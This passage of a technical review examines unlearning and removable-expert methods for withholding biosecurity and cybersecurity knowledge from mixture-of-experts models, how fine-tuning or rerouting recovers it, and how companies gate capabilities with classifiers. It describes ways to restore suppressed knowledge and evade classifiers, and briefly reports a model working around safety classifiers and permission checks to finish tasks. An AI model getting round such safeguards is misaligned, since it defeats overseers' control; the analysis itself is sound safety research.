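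Besides the invented biographies, they taught the secret arrangement Spanish and how to follow instructions. The public model showed no improvement in Spanish. On a test of instruction following, the secret arrangement won more than 85% of comparisons and the public model won about 15%. These results show that the method can keep skills learned from private data out of the public model. They are weaker evidence that it can deny people a capability, because both skills came from public datasets that anyone could use to train the public model.

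In a stricter test, El Feghali and colleagues gave a simulated attacker half of the biographies and trained the public model on that half. The model memorised those biographies but could reproduce none of the others, just like a model that had never held any. This suggests that the private training left nothing in the public arrangement that made the missing facts easier to recover, at least by this method.

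As with an adapter, the key protects only what the model learned from private data. If the public pretraining corpus included virology papers, users can draw on what the model learned from them without the key.

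## Unlearning inside experts and moving knowledge into removable ones

A company can still change an MoE model's weights after pretraining, when it is too late to filter the training data or confine virology to a module. Researchers have tried both suppressing the target knowledge inside the existing experts and moving it into new experts that the company can then delete.

### How unlearning changes a model

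Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on a forget set of text about the target subject and a retain set of general text. They minimise

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ determines how strongly the method protects general capability. The simplest forget term, gradient ascent, makes the model predict the forget set as badly as possible. Predictions can always get worse, so this can wreck the whole model. Jin, Ma and colleagues tried gradient ascent without a retain term on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, a preprint from October 2026. The biology part of WMDP fell from 83.2% to 25.0%, but MMLU fell from 82.4% to 28.1%.

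Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed alongside WMDP, changes the model's internal vectors instead. Let $h(t)$ be the vector for token $t$ at a chosen early layer, and $h_0(t)$ the same vector before unlearning. RMU picks a random direction $u$ and a large number $c$, and minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

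The first term pushes the vectors for virology text toward a single meaningless point, so the later layers receive almost nothing they can use. The second term keeps the vectors for general text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. RMU usually changes only a few layers, and the formula doesn't require removing virology knowledge from the others. Inspecting the weights doesn't show whether that knowledge remains, because the changes RMU makes are not interpretable, as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out.

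### How unlearning disturbs the router

Unlearning methods designed for models without experts do more damage to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In *SEUF* (2024, published at ACL 2025), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues tested four methods on two MoE models and two ordinary ones. On Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU lowered the WMDP score from 41.9% to 26.1%, but it also lowered MMLU from 59.8% to 35.6%. Gradient ascent did similar harm whether it changed the router, the experts or both.

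The team traced the damage to a change in which experts the model used. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, about 6 to 9 of the 64 experts in each layer initially processed most of the tokens in the forget set. As unlearning went on, the model sent more and more of these tokens to other experts. Unlearning only has to make the model worse on the forget set, and sending the tokens to experts with little knowledge of the subject does that quickly. The experts that hold the knowledge then stop processing the text, so unlearning no longer changes them. It damages their replacements instead, which the model needs for other subjects.

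Freezing the router's weights doesn't prevent this. A router scores the vectors that arrive from earlier layers, and unlearning still changes those layers.

Zhuang and colleagues' method, SEUF, restricts the changes to the expert that the target text engages most. It averages each expert's routing weight over a sample of the forget set, picks the expert with the highest average in the whole model, and trains only that expert and its part of the router. An extra term keeps the chosen expert active:

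$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \lVert g - a \rVert^2$$

Here $g$ lists the routing weights in the expert's layer, and $a$ has a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. With this restriction, RMU changed only 0.06% of the parameters and lowered Qwen1.5-MoE's WMDP score to 25.4%, while its MMLU score stayed at 53.5%. Applying RMU to a randomly chosen expert instead lowered the WMDP score only to about 35%.

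Editing more experts led to lower MMLU scores. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite's WMDP score held near 25%, its MMLU score was 51.0% after editing one expert, 46.5% after editing six in the same layer, and 25.7% after editing six spread over different layers.

One expert in one layer is unlikely to have held everything the model knew about the target, since several experts in every layer had been processing the same text. The edit more likely corrupts the vectors that pass through that expert, so that later layers can't produce the answer even though their weights haven't changed. In a separate test, Zhuang and colleagues found that 400 prompts optimised to break the unlearning recovered none of the forgotten facts. This is evidence that users can't get the facts by prompting, but it doesn't show whether the weights still contain them.

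Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, also doubt that editing one expert is enough. They point out that the experts busiest with the target text often see little of the retain set, which leaves them poorly protected. For a method that combines gradient ascent with a retain term, the gradient that reaches expert $j$ is

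$$\nabla_j L = -\,p_j^{f}\,\bar g_j^{f} + \lambda\,p_j^{r}\,\bar g_j^{r}$$

where $p_j^f$ and $p_j^r$ are the shares of forget and retain tokens that use the expert, and $\bar g_j^f$ and $\bar g_j^r$ are the average gradients from those tokens. Suppose an expert processes 30% of the forget tokens and 3% of the retain tokens. If the average gradients are about the same size and $\lambda$ is 1, the push to forget is ten times as strong as the push to preserve. Raising $\lambda$ would strengthen the protection for every expert, including those that already have enough. Xie and colleagues instead select all the experts that the forget set uses unusually often, and give extra weight to the retain tokens that pass through them. They report 9% better general capability than the strongest competing method at a similar level of forgetting.

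### Knowledge that remains on the old routes

If unlearning mostly sends questions to different experts, the original ones may still hold the answers. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, tested this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight experts per layer on each token. They first measured how far unlearning changed the routing. If $S$ is the set of experts that a token used before unlearning and $S'$ is the set afterwards, the routing stability is

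$$\text{RS} = \frac{|S \cap S'|}{|S \cup S'|}$$

averaged over many inputs and layers. It is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if every expert does. Four unlearning methods lowered it to between 0.21 and 0.45 on WMDP's cybersecurity task. At 0.21, a typical token keeps only about three of its eight original experts. The team measured this on text that the model was supposed to retain, so the figures help to explain the loss of general capability. They show only indirectly what happened to hazardous questions.

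In a second, more direct test, Zhu and colleagues simulated an adversary who has the weights and makes the unlearned model use the experts that the original model would have chosen. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions rose from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge was still in the experts. With SEUF it rose from 25% to 33%, as expected if editing a single expert leaves the others unchanged. More knowledge may remain than these scores show, because unlearning had also changed the vectors that reached these experts.

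A user who can only write prompts could do about as well. Putting five example questions in the prompt raised the unlearned model's accuracy from 26% to 38%, while the accuracy of an unlearned model without experts rose only from 25% to 27%. An expert that the router has learned to avoid is therefore much less secure than a masked one, which no prompt can activate.

Zhu and colleagues' own method, GRIP, limits how the router may change. Let $\Delta r_j$ be the change to the router's row for expert $j$. For every retain token $x$ that used the expert before unlearning, GRIP requires

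$$\Delta r_j \cdot x = 0$$

so the expert's score for that token stays the same. For other tokens the score may change, provided the expert doesn't rise into the top eight. In practice the team enforces these rules approximately, on small batches of text. The experts themselves remain free to change, so unlearning can act on all of them.

With GRIP, routing stability stayed at 0.94 or higher. MMLU after RMU was 65%, compared with 35% without GRIP and about 70% for the original model. Restoring the original choice of experts now raised the cybersecurity score only from 24% to 27%, so most of the knowledge that had remained accessible through the old routes seems to be gone. The experiment doesn't test fine-tuning, which an adversary with the weights could also try.

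Even when unlearning works well, it overwrites the weights, so a company that wants to give virologists knowledge it withholds from the public has to keep a second complete model. Storing that knowledge in a removable part would avoid this.

### How REX separates the target knowledge

Jin and colleagues designed REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) to create a removable part in an already trained MoE model. They tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which have 256 routed experts per layer, and on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. They targeted biosecurity and cybersecurity separately.

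REX begins by copying experts. Choosing those that target text uses most would tend to select general-purpose experts, which are busy on every kind of text. The team therefore subtracts general use from target use:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{target}} - f_i^{\text{general}}$$

where $f_i$ is the share of tokens that use expert $i$. An expert that processes 40% of biosecurity tokens and 38% of general tokens scores only 0.02, while one that processes 15% and 1% scores 0.14. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the highest scores, along with their rows in the router. It also scales down the originals by a factor of 0.3 to 0.7. At full strength they would compete with their copies for target tokens, and setting them to zero would badly damage general capability.

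The team then trains the enlarged model on both kinds of text under a masking rule like SGTM's. Target text can update only the new experts, general text can update only the original ones, and both can update the router. The attention layers, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen during this stage. The new experts are also masked on general text, so the model has to process that text without them. Because biosecurity text doesn't update the original experts, the team expects their knowledge of the subject to fade.

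Two additional losses train the router to send each kind of text to the right experts. The mass loss concerns $\bar z$, the average share of routing weight that the new experts receive:

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h - \bar z) & \text{on target text} \\ \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z - \tau_s) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

The team sets $\tau_h$ to 0.65 or 0.75 and $\tau_s$ to 0.02, so training penalizes the router when the new experts get less weight than $\tau_h$ on target text or more than $\tau_s$ on general text.

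An expert can have a small weight and still take one of the eight places. The rank loss is meant to keep the new experts out of those places on general text:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\big)\big]$$

Here $s_K$ is the lowest score among the original experts that would be selected, and $h_{\max}$ is the highest score of any new expert. The loss is zero when every new expert scores at least $\delta$ below $s_K$.

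Training changed the routing a lot but did not fully meet these targets. The new experts' share of routing weight on biosecurity text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. Their share on general text was much lower, but in the Intern-S2 biosecurity run it was still 20%, ten times the intended ceiling.

Finally, the team deletes the new experts and applies a light RMU pass to the expert networks in three early layers. This produces the reduced model for the public. Putting the deleted experts back gives the full model for approved users.

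### What deletion and RMU each contribute

On WMDP's biology questions, Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% as a full model and 32.4% as a reduced one. Intern-S2 scored 61.9% and 29.6%, and Gemma 4 scored 71.0% and 33.6%. On the cybersecurity questions, all three reduced models scored between 26% and 30%.

Jin and colleagues also tested deletion and RMU separately, and the results give a rather different impression of what the removable experts do. The table shows biology scores, where guessing would score 25%.

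| Model | Original | Experts deleted, no RMU | RMU on the original model | Experts deleted, then RMU | Deleted experts restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% | 80.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% | 71.0% |

Deletion alone left Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 with about two thirds of their original margin above chance, and Gemma 4 with more than four fifths, so the remaining parameters still held much of the knowledge. RMU alone lowered the scores much further. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but improved on RMU by only 4 to 15 points.

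Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts store the target knowledge, because restoring them raises Qwen3.5's score from 32.4% back to 80.8%. But the model scored 62.9% without them before the RMU pass, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. RMU changed only three early layers, so much of the knowledge behind the 62.9% is probably still in the rest of the model. In those three layers, the restored experts may let biosecurity tokens bypass the weights that RMU altered, making the knowledge in later layers usable again. Restoring the new experts in those three layers alone would test this explanation. If the score recovered most of the way, much of the knowledge had never moved into the new experts.

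The training settings also cast doubt on whether knowledge moved into the new experts. In four of the six runs, including Qwen3.5 on biosecurity, the team kept the copied experts fixed while training the router and the original experts. The copies therefore contained only what the originals had held at the start, apart from a little random noise.

REX therefore doesn't meet the no-trace condition, because the parts frozen during the main training stage were all trained on biosecurity text in pretraining. The RMU pass hides much of the remaining knowledge from users who ask ordinary questions, but ordinary fine-tuning brought some of it back in all three models.

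The results still show that the choice of experts matters. As a control on Intern-S2, the team deleted eight random original experts from each layer and kept the new ones. Over five random selections, the average biology score was 78.9%, compared with 79.4% before the deletion. Deleting the new experts instead lowered it to 64.3%, while MMLU was almost the same in both cases. This control is fairly easy to beat, because eight random experts out of more than 250 contribute little to performance on any subject. A harder control would delete the experts most active on biosecurity text in the original model, to show how much REX's training adds beyond choosing the right experts.

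Another experiment on Intern-S2 gives some idea of what the training rules add. With only the rule about which experts each text can update, the biology score after deletion was 68.4%. The full set of rules lowered it to 64.3% and also lowered the MMLU score by one point. *Don't Forget It!* reports that the biology test has 1,273 questions, so the four-point difference is probably more than sampling error. But the team trained with only one random seed, and another run might give a different gap.

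The evidence for REX is also limited because it comes from a recent preprint and because WMDP is multiple choice. Free-response questions would better show what a user could get from the reduced model.

### The cost to neighbouring subjects

REX's reduced models lost 4 to 6 points on MMLU in the biosecurity runs, mostly on the subjects closest to the target. Biology and health make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decrease. Qwen3.5's score on these subjects fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score on the other subjects fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity had a similar effect on computer science, where Qwen3.5's score fell from 81.8% to 58.5%.

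Removing cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma 4 also damaged its ability in maths, a less related subject. Its score on the GSM8K test fell from 71.4% to 53.6%.

RMU without deletion did much less damage to neighbouring subjects. It left Intern-S2 at 85.8% on biology and health, compared with 68.2% for REX, though their WMDP scores differed by less than 4 points. Jin and colleagues see this as evidence that RMU only suppresses answers to the hazardous questions, while deletion also removes the knowledge around them. Another explanation is that deletion is less precise and removes ordinary biology that the developer wanted to keep. Both may be true, since a model that knows a lot of biology is also easier to teach virology. Either way, a medical student using the public version would get noticeably worse answers.

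Restoring the deleted experts would give approved users most of the target knowledge back, but the model would not quite match the original. After restoration, Qwen3.5 still scored 2.3 points lower on MMLU than it had originally, and Intern-S2 scored 21.5 points lower on the hazardous biology questions that approved users would presumably need answered.

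## Fine-tuning tests of whether a removed capability returns

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and companies fine-tune their own models before release. Either kind of fine-tuning can restore a capability that deletion or unlearning removed.

Roland and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger (2024), *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, as evidence that fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly restore what unlearning suppressed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* summarizes Doshi and Stickland (2024), *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, as finding that this can happen even when the training text is unrelated to the target subject. Shilov and colleagues cite O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Deep Ignorance*, for the finding that data filtering withstands fine-tuning attacks better than unlearning does. Removing experts or adapters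 might withstand fine-tuning as poorly as unlearning or as well as data filtering.

Researchers have tested three of the methods described earlier, under very different conditions.

| Method | Fine-tuning text | Budget | Who might do this |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | Half biology, half other Wikipedia articles | Up to 92 million biology tokens | Someone with the weights and a large collection of biology texts |
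| GRAM | The removed subject | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | Someone with the weights, or a hosted fine-tuning customer, with a small collection |
| REX | General instruction data without the life sciences | 250 million tokens | The developer before release, or an ordinary user afterwards |

### Why relearning can be cheaper than learning

Suppose a model has learned 1,000 facts about viruses, and an unlearning method disturbs a few early layers so that later layers can't use any of those facts. Because all 1,000 failures have the same cause, fine-tuning that undoes the disturbance brings back every fact, including those the fine-tuning text never mentions. A model that never learned the facts would have to learn each one from that text.

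If $N$ is the number of facts, $b$ the information needed to specify one of them, and $r$ the information needed to undo the disturbance, the two costs are roughly

$$C_{\text{recover}} \approx r, \qquad C_{\text{learn}} \approx N b$$

If $b$ is 20 bits and $r$ is 200 bits, recovery takes as much information as learning ten new facts, while learning all 1,000 takes 20,000 bits. These numbers are invented, but Donoway and colleagues' experiments with very few trained parameters suggest that $r$ can be small. The sketch also overstates how much information learning from nothing takes, because facts overlap.

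It is less obvious why fine-tuning on unrelated text would help restore the capability. RMU has to disturb the model's vectors for virology text while leaving everything else unchanged, which probably requires a fairly precise adjustment of the weights. Later training on law or cookery does not reinforce that adjustment, so the weights may drift away from it.

Deleting an expert or adapter should make a capability harder to recover, because adjusting the remaining weights cannot bring back information that only the deleted weights held. But if the remaining weights hold much of the same information, fine-tuning only has to make it usable again.

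### Relearning biology from a large collection

Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM, which reserves part of every layer for the target subject, on the models from their Wikipedia experiment. They fine-tuned all the weights on equal amounts of biology and other text, and measured how much biology text each model needed to predict biology articles as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data. The Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion).

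| How the team removed biology | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed | As a share of the corpus's biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 10% |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million | 62% |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million | 67% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 67% |

RMU had changed only the feed-forward weights in 3 of the model's 16 layers, so its quick recovery is not surprising. SGTM took seven times as much biology text to recover, the same amount as the strict filter. This is good evidence that deleting the slice did more than hide the biology, at least in a model with 254 million parameters.

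SGTM's model may also have relearned slowly because it was weaker overall, as it did slightly worse than the filtered models on general text. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier versions of the filtered models, saved when their general performance was close to SGTM's. SGTM still needed about as many steps as the weakly filtered model, so general weakness can't fully explain the slow relearning.

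In the same check, SGTM's prediction error on biology at first fell faster than the weakly filtered model's, and the two curves met only later. The team thinks SGTM may have erased some of the biology superficially. An attacker with a small budget would benefit from this early phase, which the totals in the table don't show.

The totals also depend on a strict standard for recovery. Someone who wants help with one procedure doesn't need a model that predicts every kind of biology article as well as the original did, and might get that help with far fewer than 92 million tokens. Prediction error doesn't show how many tokens that would take.

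Undoing either SGTM or the strict filter took less than 4% of the original training effort, even with the full 350 steps of fine-tuning. Each of those steps used about half a million tokens, the same as a step of pretraining, and pretraining took 9,689 steps. The attacker's main difficulty would be collecting the text. General biology text is easy to collect because Wikipedia is public, but text on the most dangerous parts of virology may be much harder to find in bulk.

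### Relearning from a small sample

Roland and colleagues gave their simulated attacker far less text. In their experiments on children's stories, they fine-tuned each model on 128 short sequences (about 33,000 tokens) from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios on the removed topics, with an ordinary model scoring 1. The last column shows how much of the gap to 1 fine-tuning closed.

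| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 | 41% |
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 | 38% |
| Adapters on a filtered base model | 0.69 | 0.77 | 27% |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 | 89% |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 | 6% |

MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on the target text. Fine-tuning on a small sample of stories nearly reversed it. GRAM behaved almost exactly like filtering, and the difference between 0.86 and 0.87 is well within the margin of error.

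A relearning result is hard to interpret without the model's general score. DEMix looks like the most secure method in the table only because it was a poor model. It scored just 0.25 on the general stories it was supposed to handle well, and it recovered little because it had learned little to begin with. The adapters' low figures may have the same cause to a lesser degree, since that model scored 0.84 on general stories, compared with 0.96 for filtering.

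GRAM's resistance to fine-tuning depends heavily on the auxiliary spread, the setting that determines how often text on a restricted subject also trains the shared core. When the team kept all of this text out of the core, the ratio on removed topics after fine-tuning was 0.78. When all of it trained the core, the ratio was 0.97, so the attacker regained nearly everything. A developer who raises the setting to improve the full model also makes the reduced model easier to restore.

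Adding more restricted topics weakened GRAM only modestly. With 4 to 20 topics, the ratio on removed topics after fine-tuning ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, below the ratio of about 0.9 on topics the model kept.

In the test on virology and the other real subjects, the half-million-token sample equaled about fifty research papers of 10,000 tokens each, or about 1.3% of the text on each subject that the 800-million-parameter model was originally trained on. The simulated attacker could train on the sample up to 200 times, so the amount of data was the main limit. After this fine-tuning, GRAM and the adapters were still about as far behind the ordinary model as the filtered models were, while MaxEnt had lost most of its effect.

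The attacker in this test used only half a million tokens, which matters when comparing the result with SGTM's. Shilov and colleagues' attacker used about 175 times as many on a smaller model. GRAM may well resist an attack of that size for as long as filtering does, but this test can't establish that.

The same fixed budget makes the trend with model size harder to interpret. As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered less of the removed subjects, but the larger models had also trained on more text. The attacker's half a million tokens equalled about 22% of the smallest full model's text on a subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest one's. Roland and colleagues accept that this partly explains the trend.

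A fixed budget is still a reasonable choice because an attacker's collection of papers doesn't grow when a company trains a larger model, although a determined attacker would look for more. But like the ratios before fine-tuning, the trend shows only that an attacker with a fixed budget falls further behind the full model. It doesn't show that the attacker ends up with a weaker virology assistant.

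### Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* also tests whether the effects of REX's two steps, deleting the added experts and running the light RMU pass, survive the training a developer would normally do before release. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights on 250 million tokens of general instruction data with the life-science subsets removed. They did the same to models that had undergone other unlearning methods.

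The paper's main result is for biosecurity on Qwen3.5. A separately tuned version of RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3% on the hazardous biology questions, close to the original model's 83.2%. REX rose from 32.4% to only 42.8%.

The team got the 42.8% by putting the deleted experts back, fine-tuning the full model, and then deleting the experts again. A developer can do this before publishing a model, but somebody who downloads the reduced model can't, because they don't have the deleted experts. When the team fine-tuned the reduced model directly, which is closer to what an outside user would do, it reached 63.0%.

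| Biology questions | Original | REX before fine-tuning | REX fine-tuned with its experts, which the team then deleted | REX fine-tuned without its experts | RMU before | RMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 63.0% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 55.7% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

To compare methods that start from different scores, the team calculates how much of each method's original reduction is left:

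$$\text{share kept} = \frac{W_B - W_{\text{after}}}{W_B - W_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $W_B$ is the original model's score, and the other two terms are the scores before and after fine-tuning. For REX on Qwen3.5, fine-tuned with its experts in place, this gives

$$\frac{83.2 - 42.8}{83.2 - 32.4} = \frac{40.4}{50.8} \approx 80\%$$

For the reduced model that the team fine-tuned directly, it gives

$$\frac{83.2 - 63.0}{83.2 - 32.4} = \frac{20.2}{50.8} \approx 40\%$$

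and for RMU

$$\frac{83.2 - 78.3}{83.2 - 44.1} = \frac{4.9}{39.1} \approx 13\%$$

The order is the same on the other two models. Intern-S2 kept 53% with its experts in place during fine-tuning, 35% without them and 3% with RMU. Gemma 4 kept 83%, 51% and 36%.

A method can score well on this measure even if it removed little of the capability in the first place. NPO, another unlearning method in the comparison, lowered Qwen3.5's score only from 83.2% to 76.4%, and after fine-tuning the score was 76.0%. NPO thus kept 106% of its reduction, even though the model retained most of its biology knowledge.

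Jin and colleagues claim that REX is the only method in their comparison whose removal persists through later fine-tuning. The evidence supports this for the developer's own fine-tuning but is much weaker for fine-tuning by an outside user, who on Qwen3.5 could undo 60% of the reduction without deliberately using any biology text. The nine methods in the comparison include none of the "tamper-resistant" ones that the paper discusses, which researchers designed to survive fine-tuning, so REX beat methods that mostly weren't built for this test.

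### What came back in REX

The direct fine-tuning result also helps separate the effects of REX's two steps, expert deletion and the RMU pass. Qwen3.5 scored 62.9% after deletion alone and 63.0% after deletion, RMU and fine-tuning. Intern-S2 scored 64.3% and 64.6%. In these two models, fine-tuning seems to have reversed almost all of RMU's effect and left the effect of the deletion in place. Gemma 4 scored 70.2% after deletion alone and 55.7% after the whole sequence, so part of RMU's effect survived.

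Another comparison supports this reading. The team applied the same RMU pass to the original models without deleting any experts, then fine-tuned them. These models ended about 16 points above those with experts deleted as well. Deletion therefore had a lasting effect on what an ordinary user would recover, though a smaller one than the headline result suggests.

It is less clear why leaving the experts in place during fine-tuning helped so much. Jin and colleagues argue that the router sends text related to biosecurity to the added experts, so deleting those experts also removes what the model learned from that text. But the life-science subsets had been removed from the instruction data, so it may have contained little such text. Perhaps the restored experts also made the full model work well enough that fine-tuning did less to repair the layers RMU had disturbed. Measuring how much of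 the instruction data reached the added experts would help decide between these explanations.

If a company offers hosted fine-tuning, screening customers' uploads for biology might not prevent recovery, since training on data without the life-science subsets still raised the reduced model's score by 30 points. Because the company runs the training itself, it could instead fine-tune the full model on the customer's data and delete the experts before serving it. Whether this would work against a customer who uploads virology papers is unknown, because the paper contains no relearning test on hazardous text.

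Cybersecurity was harder to restore in these tests. On Qwen3.5, REX scored 27.3% after fine-tuning with the experts in place and 35.9% without them, compared with 40.6% for RMU and 57.6% for the original model. On Gemma 4, though, REX would have been no better than ordinary unlearning against an outside user. The reduced model scored 35.7% when fine-tuned directly, the same as RMU, and another unlearning method scored 35.5%.

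### Recovered knowledge and newly taught knowledge

When a reduced model improves after fine-tuning on virology, the improvement may come partly from recovered knowledge and partly from new knowledge in the training text. Only the recovered knowledge is evidence against the removal method.

A researcher can separate the two by training on some facts and testing on others. Suppose the original model knew 200 facts about viruses, and the reduced model can answer questions about 30% of them. The researcher fine-tunes it on 100 of the facts and tests it on the other 100. A score of 90% on the first group is not very informative, because any competent model can learn facts that it sees repeatedly. A rise from 30% to 70% on the second group is much more informative.

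Some of that rise could still have an innocent explanation. The training may have taught the model how to answer this type of question, or the first group of facts may have helped it to work out some of the second. To allow for this, the researcher gives a data-filtered model the same training and subtracts its improvement:

$$R = \big(s^{\text{after}}_{\text{reduced}} - s^{\text{before}}_{\text{reduced}}\big) - \big(s^{\text{after}}_{\text{filtered}} - s^{\text{before}}_{\text{filtered}}\big)$$

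Each $s$ is a score on the untaught facts. If the filtered model improves from 30% to 38%, then $R$ is $40 - 8 = 32$ points, and about 32 points of the 40-point improvement probably came from knowledge that survived the removal.

The method works best when the facts are independent, like those in El Feghali and colleagues' invented biographies. In virology, knowing one fact can help a model guess others. A model that learns how one virus enters a cell, for example, can make a better guess about a related virus. A careful test would therefore use details that nobody could infer, such as measurements from separate papers. The filtered model matters more here because it shows how well a model can do by inference alone.

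The SGTM and GRAM teams fine-tuned on some documents and measured prediction error on others, but they didn't separate the documents by fact, so the same biology facts could easily appear in both sets. The evidence on whether knowledge survived therefore comes mainly from comparisons with filtered models. If deleting SGTM's slice had left a lot of biology ready to use, its model should have reached the target error well before the filtered ones, but it didn't. This comparison can still miss a small amount of surviving knowledge, especially knowledge that helps only at the start of fine-tuning.

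REX's test comes closer to the ideal in one respect, because the team tried to leave the life sciences out of the instruction data. Nearly all the hazardous biology questions therefore cover material that the training was not meant to teach, and most of the rise from 32.4% to 63.0% on Qwen3.5 is probably recovery. Better test-taking seems unlikely to explain much of the rise, because the same training raised the original model's score by less than one point, although a damaged model might benefit more. Some biology may also have remained in other subsets of the data.

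Jin and colleagues had no filtered model to compare with. Shilov and colleagues could train filtered models because theirs were small, but doing this for a model like Qwen3.5 would mean repeating all of pretraining without the biosecurity text, which would be expensive. A cheaper partial test would fine-tune both REX's reduced model and the RMU model on half of the biosecurity topics and compare their scores on the rest. This would show whether deleting experts keeps its advantage when an attacker has some of the relevant papers, but not how close REX comes to a model that never learned the subject.

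## How AI companies withhold capabilities in practice, and what documents and tools can supply

Relearning is mainly a concern for models that people can download or fine-tune. Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on servers they control, and in 2026 each released a model to the public while reserving some of its capabilities for approved users.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

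Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted people and organisations. Deleting experts from Fable would make its weights differ from those of Mythos, whereas masking them would not. For cybersecurity, however, Anthropic describes a mechanism other than masking.

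A probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations, screens all of Fable's traffic. When it flags a conversation as related to cybersecurity, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block it. On most interfaces, a flagged request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the previous version, Fable 5, also sent certain biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

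This is a little like masking an expert, because the request goes to a substitute and the user still gets a fluent answer. The user loses less when the substitute is better. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable performed almost the same as the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does.

That conclusion depends on the classifiers detecting real attacks as reliably as they detect evaluation tasks. Evaluation tasks are openly about cybersecurity, but an attacker would try to disguise a request. If the disguise works, the attacker gets an answer from the same weights that Mythos uses. Anthropic calls jailbreaking the safeguards "extremely difficult, though not impossible". A masked expert stays off however the user words the request.

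The safeguards also have to work when the model itself tries to get around them. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task, though in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

Classifiers can make distinctions that a mask can't. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its safeguards block other work that could help an attacker. Both probably draw on much of the same knowledge, so masking the relevant experts would disable both. But classifiers also block some legitimate work, and Anthropic expects Fable's to keep doing so.

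Anthropic also offers part of the restricted capability as a narrow service. Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, and every Claude Enterprise customer can use it without direct access to Mythos. Its interface is narrow, like that of one of Drexler's task-specific services, but the model behind it is fully general.

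### Refusals, access tiers and a separately trained model

OpenAI uses similar methods for GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

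Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that the public version of Astra will review code for security problems and write patches, but refuses requests such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced features to a small group of testers at launch, then give approved defenders access through a programme called Daybreak.

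OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests, and adds classifiers and monitoring in case the refusals fail. On the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Answers to the other 8.5% would reach an attacker unless another safeguard stopped them. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's training also lets the company make refusals stricter for users it considers high-risk. Stricter refusals change what the model will do for a user but leave the capability in its weights.

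OpenAI has also trained separate cybersecurity models for approved users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduces GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing authentication, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% and Sol completed 1.5%. A version of Sol for approved users, without the external classifiers, completed only 2.0%, so Sol's own refusals account for nearly all of the difference.

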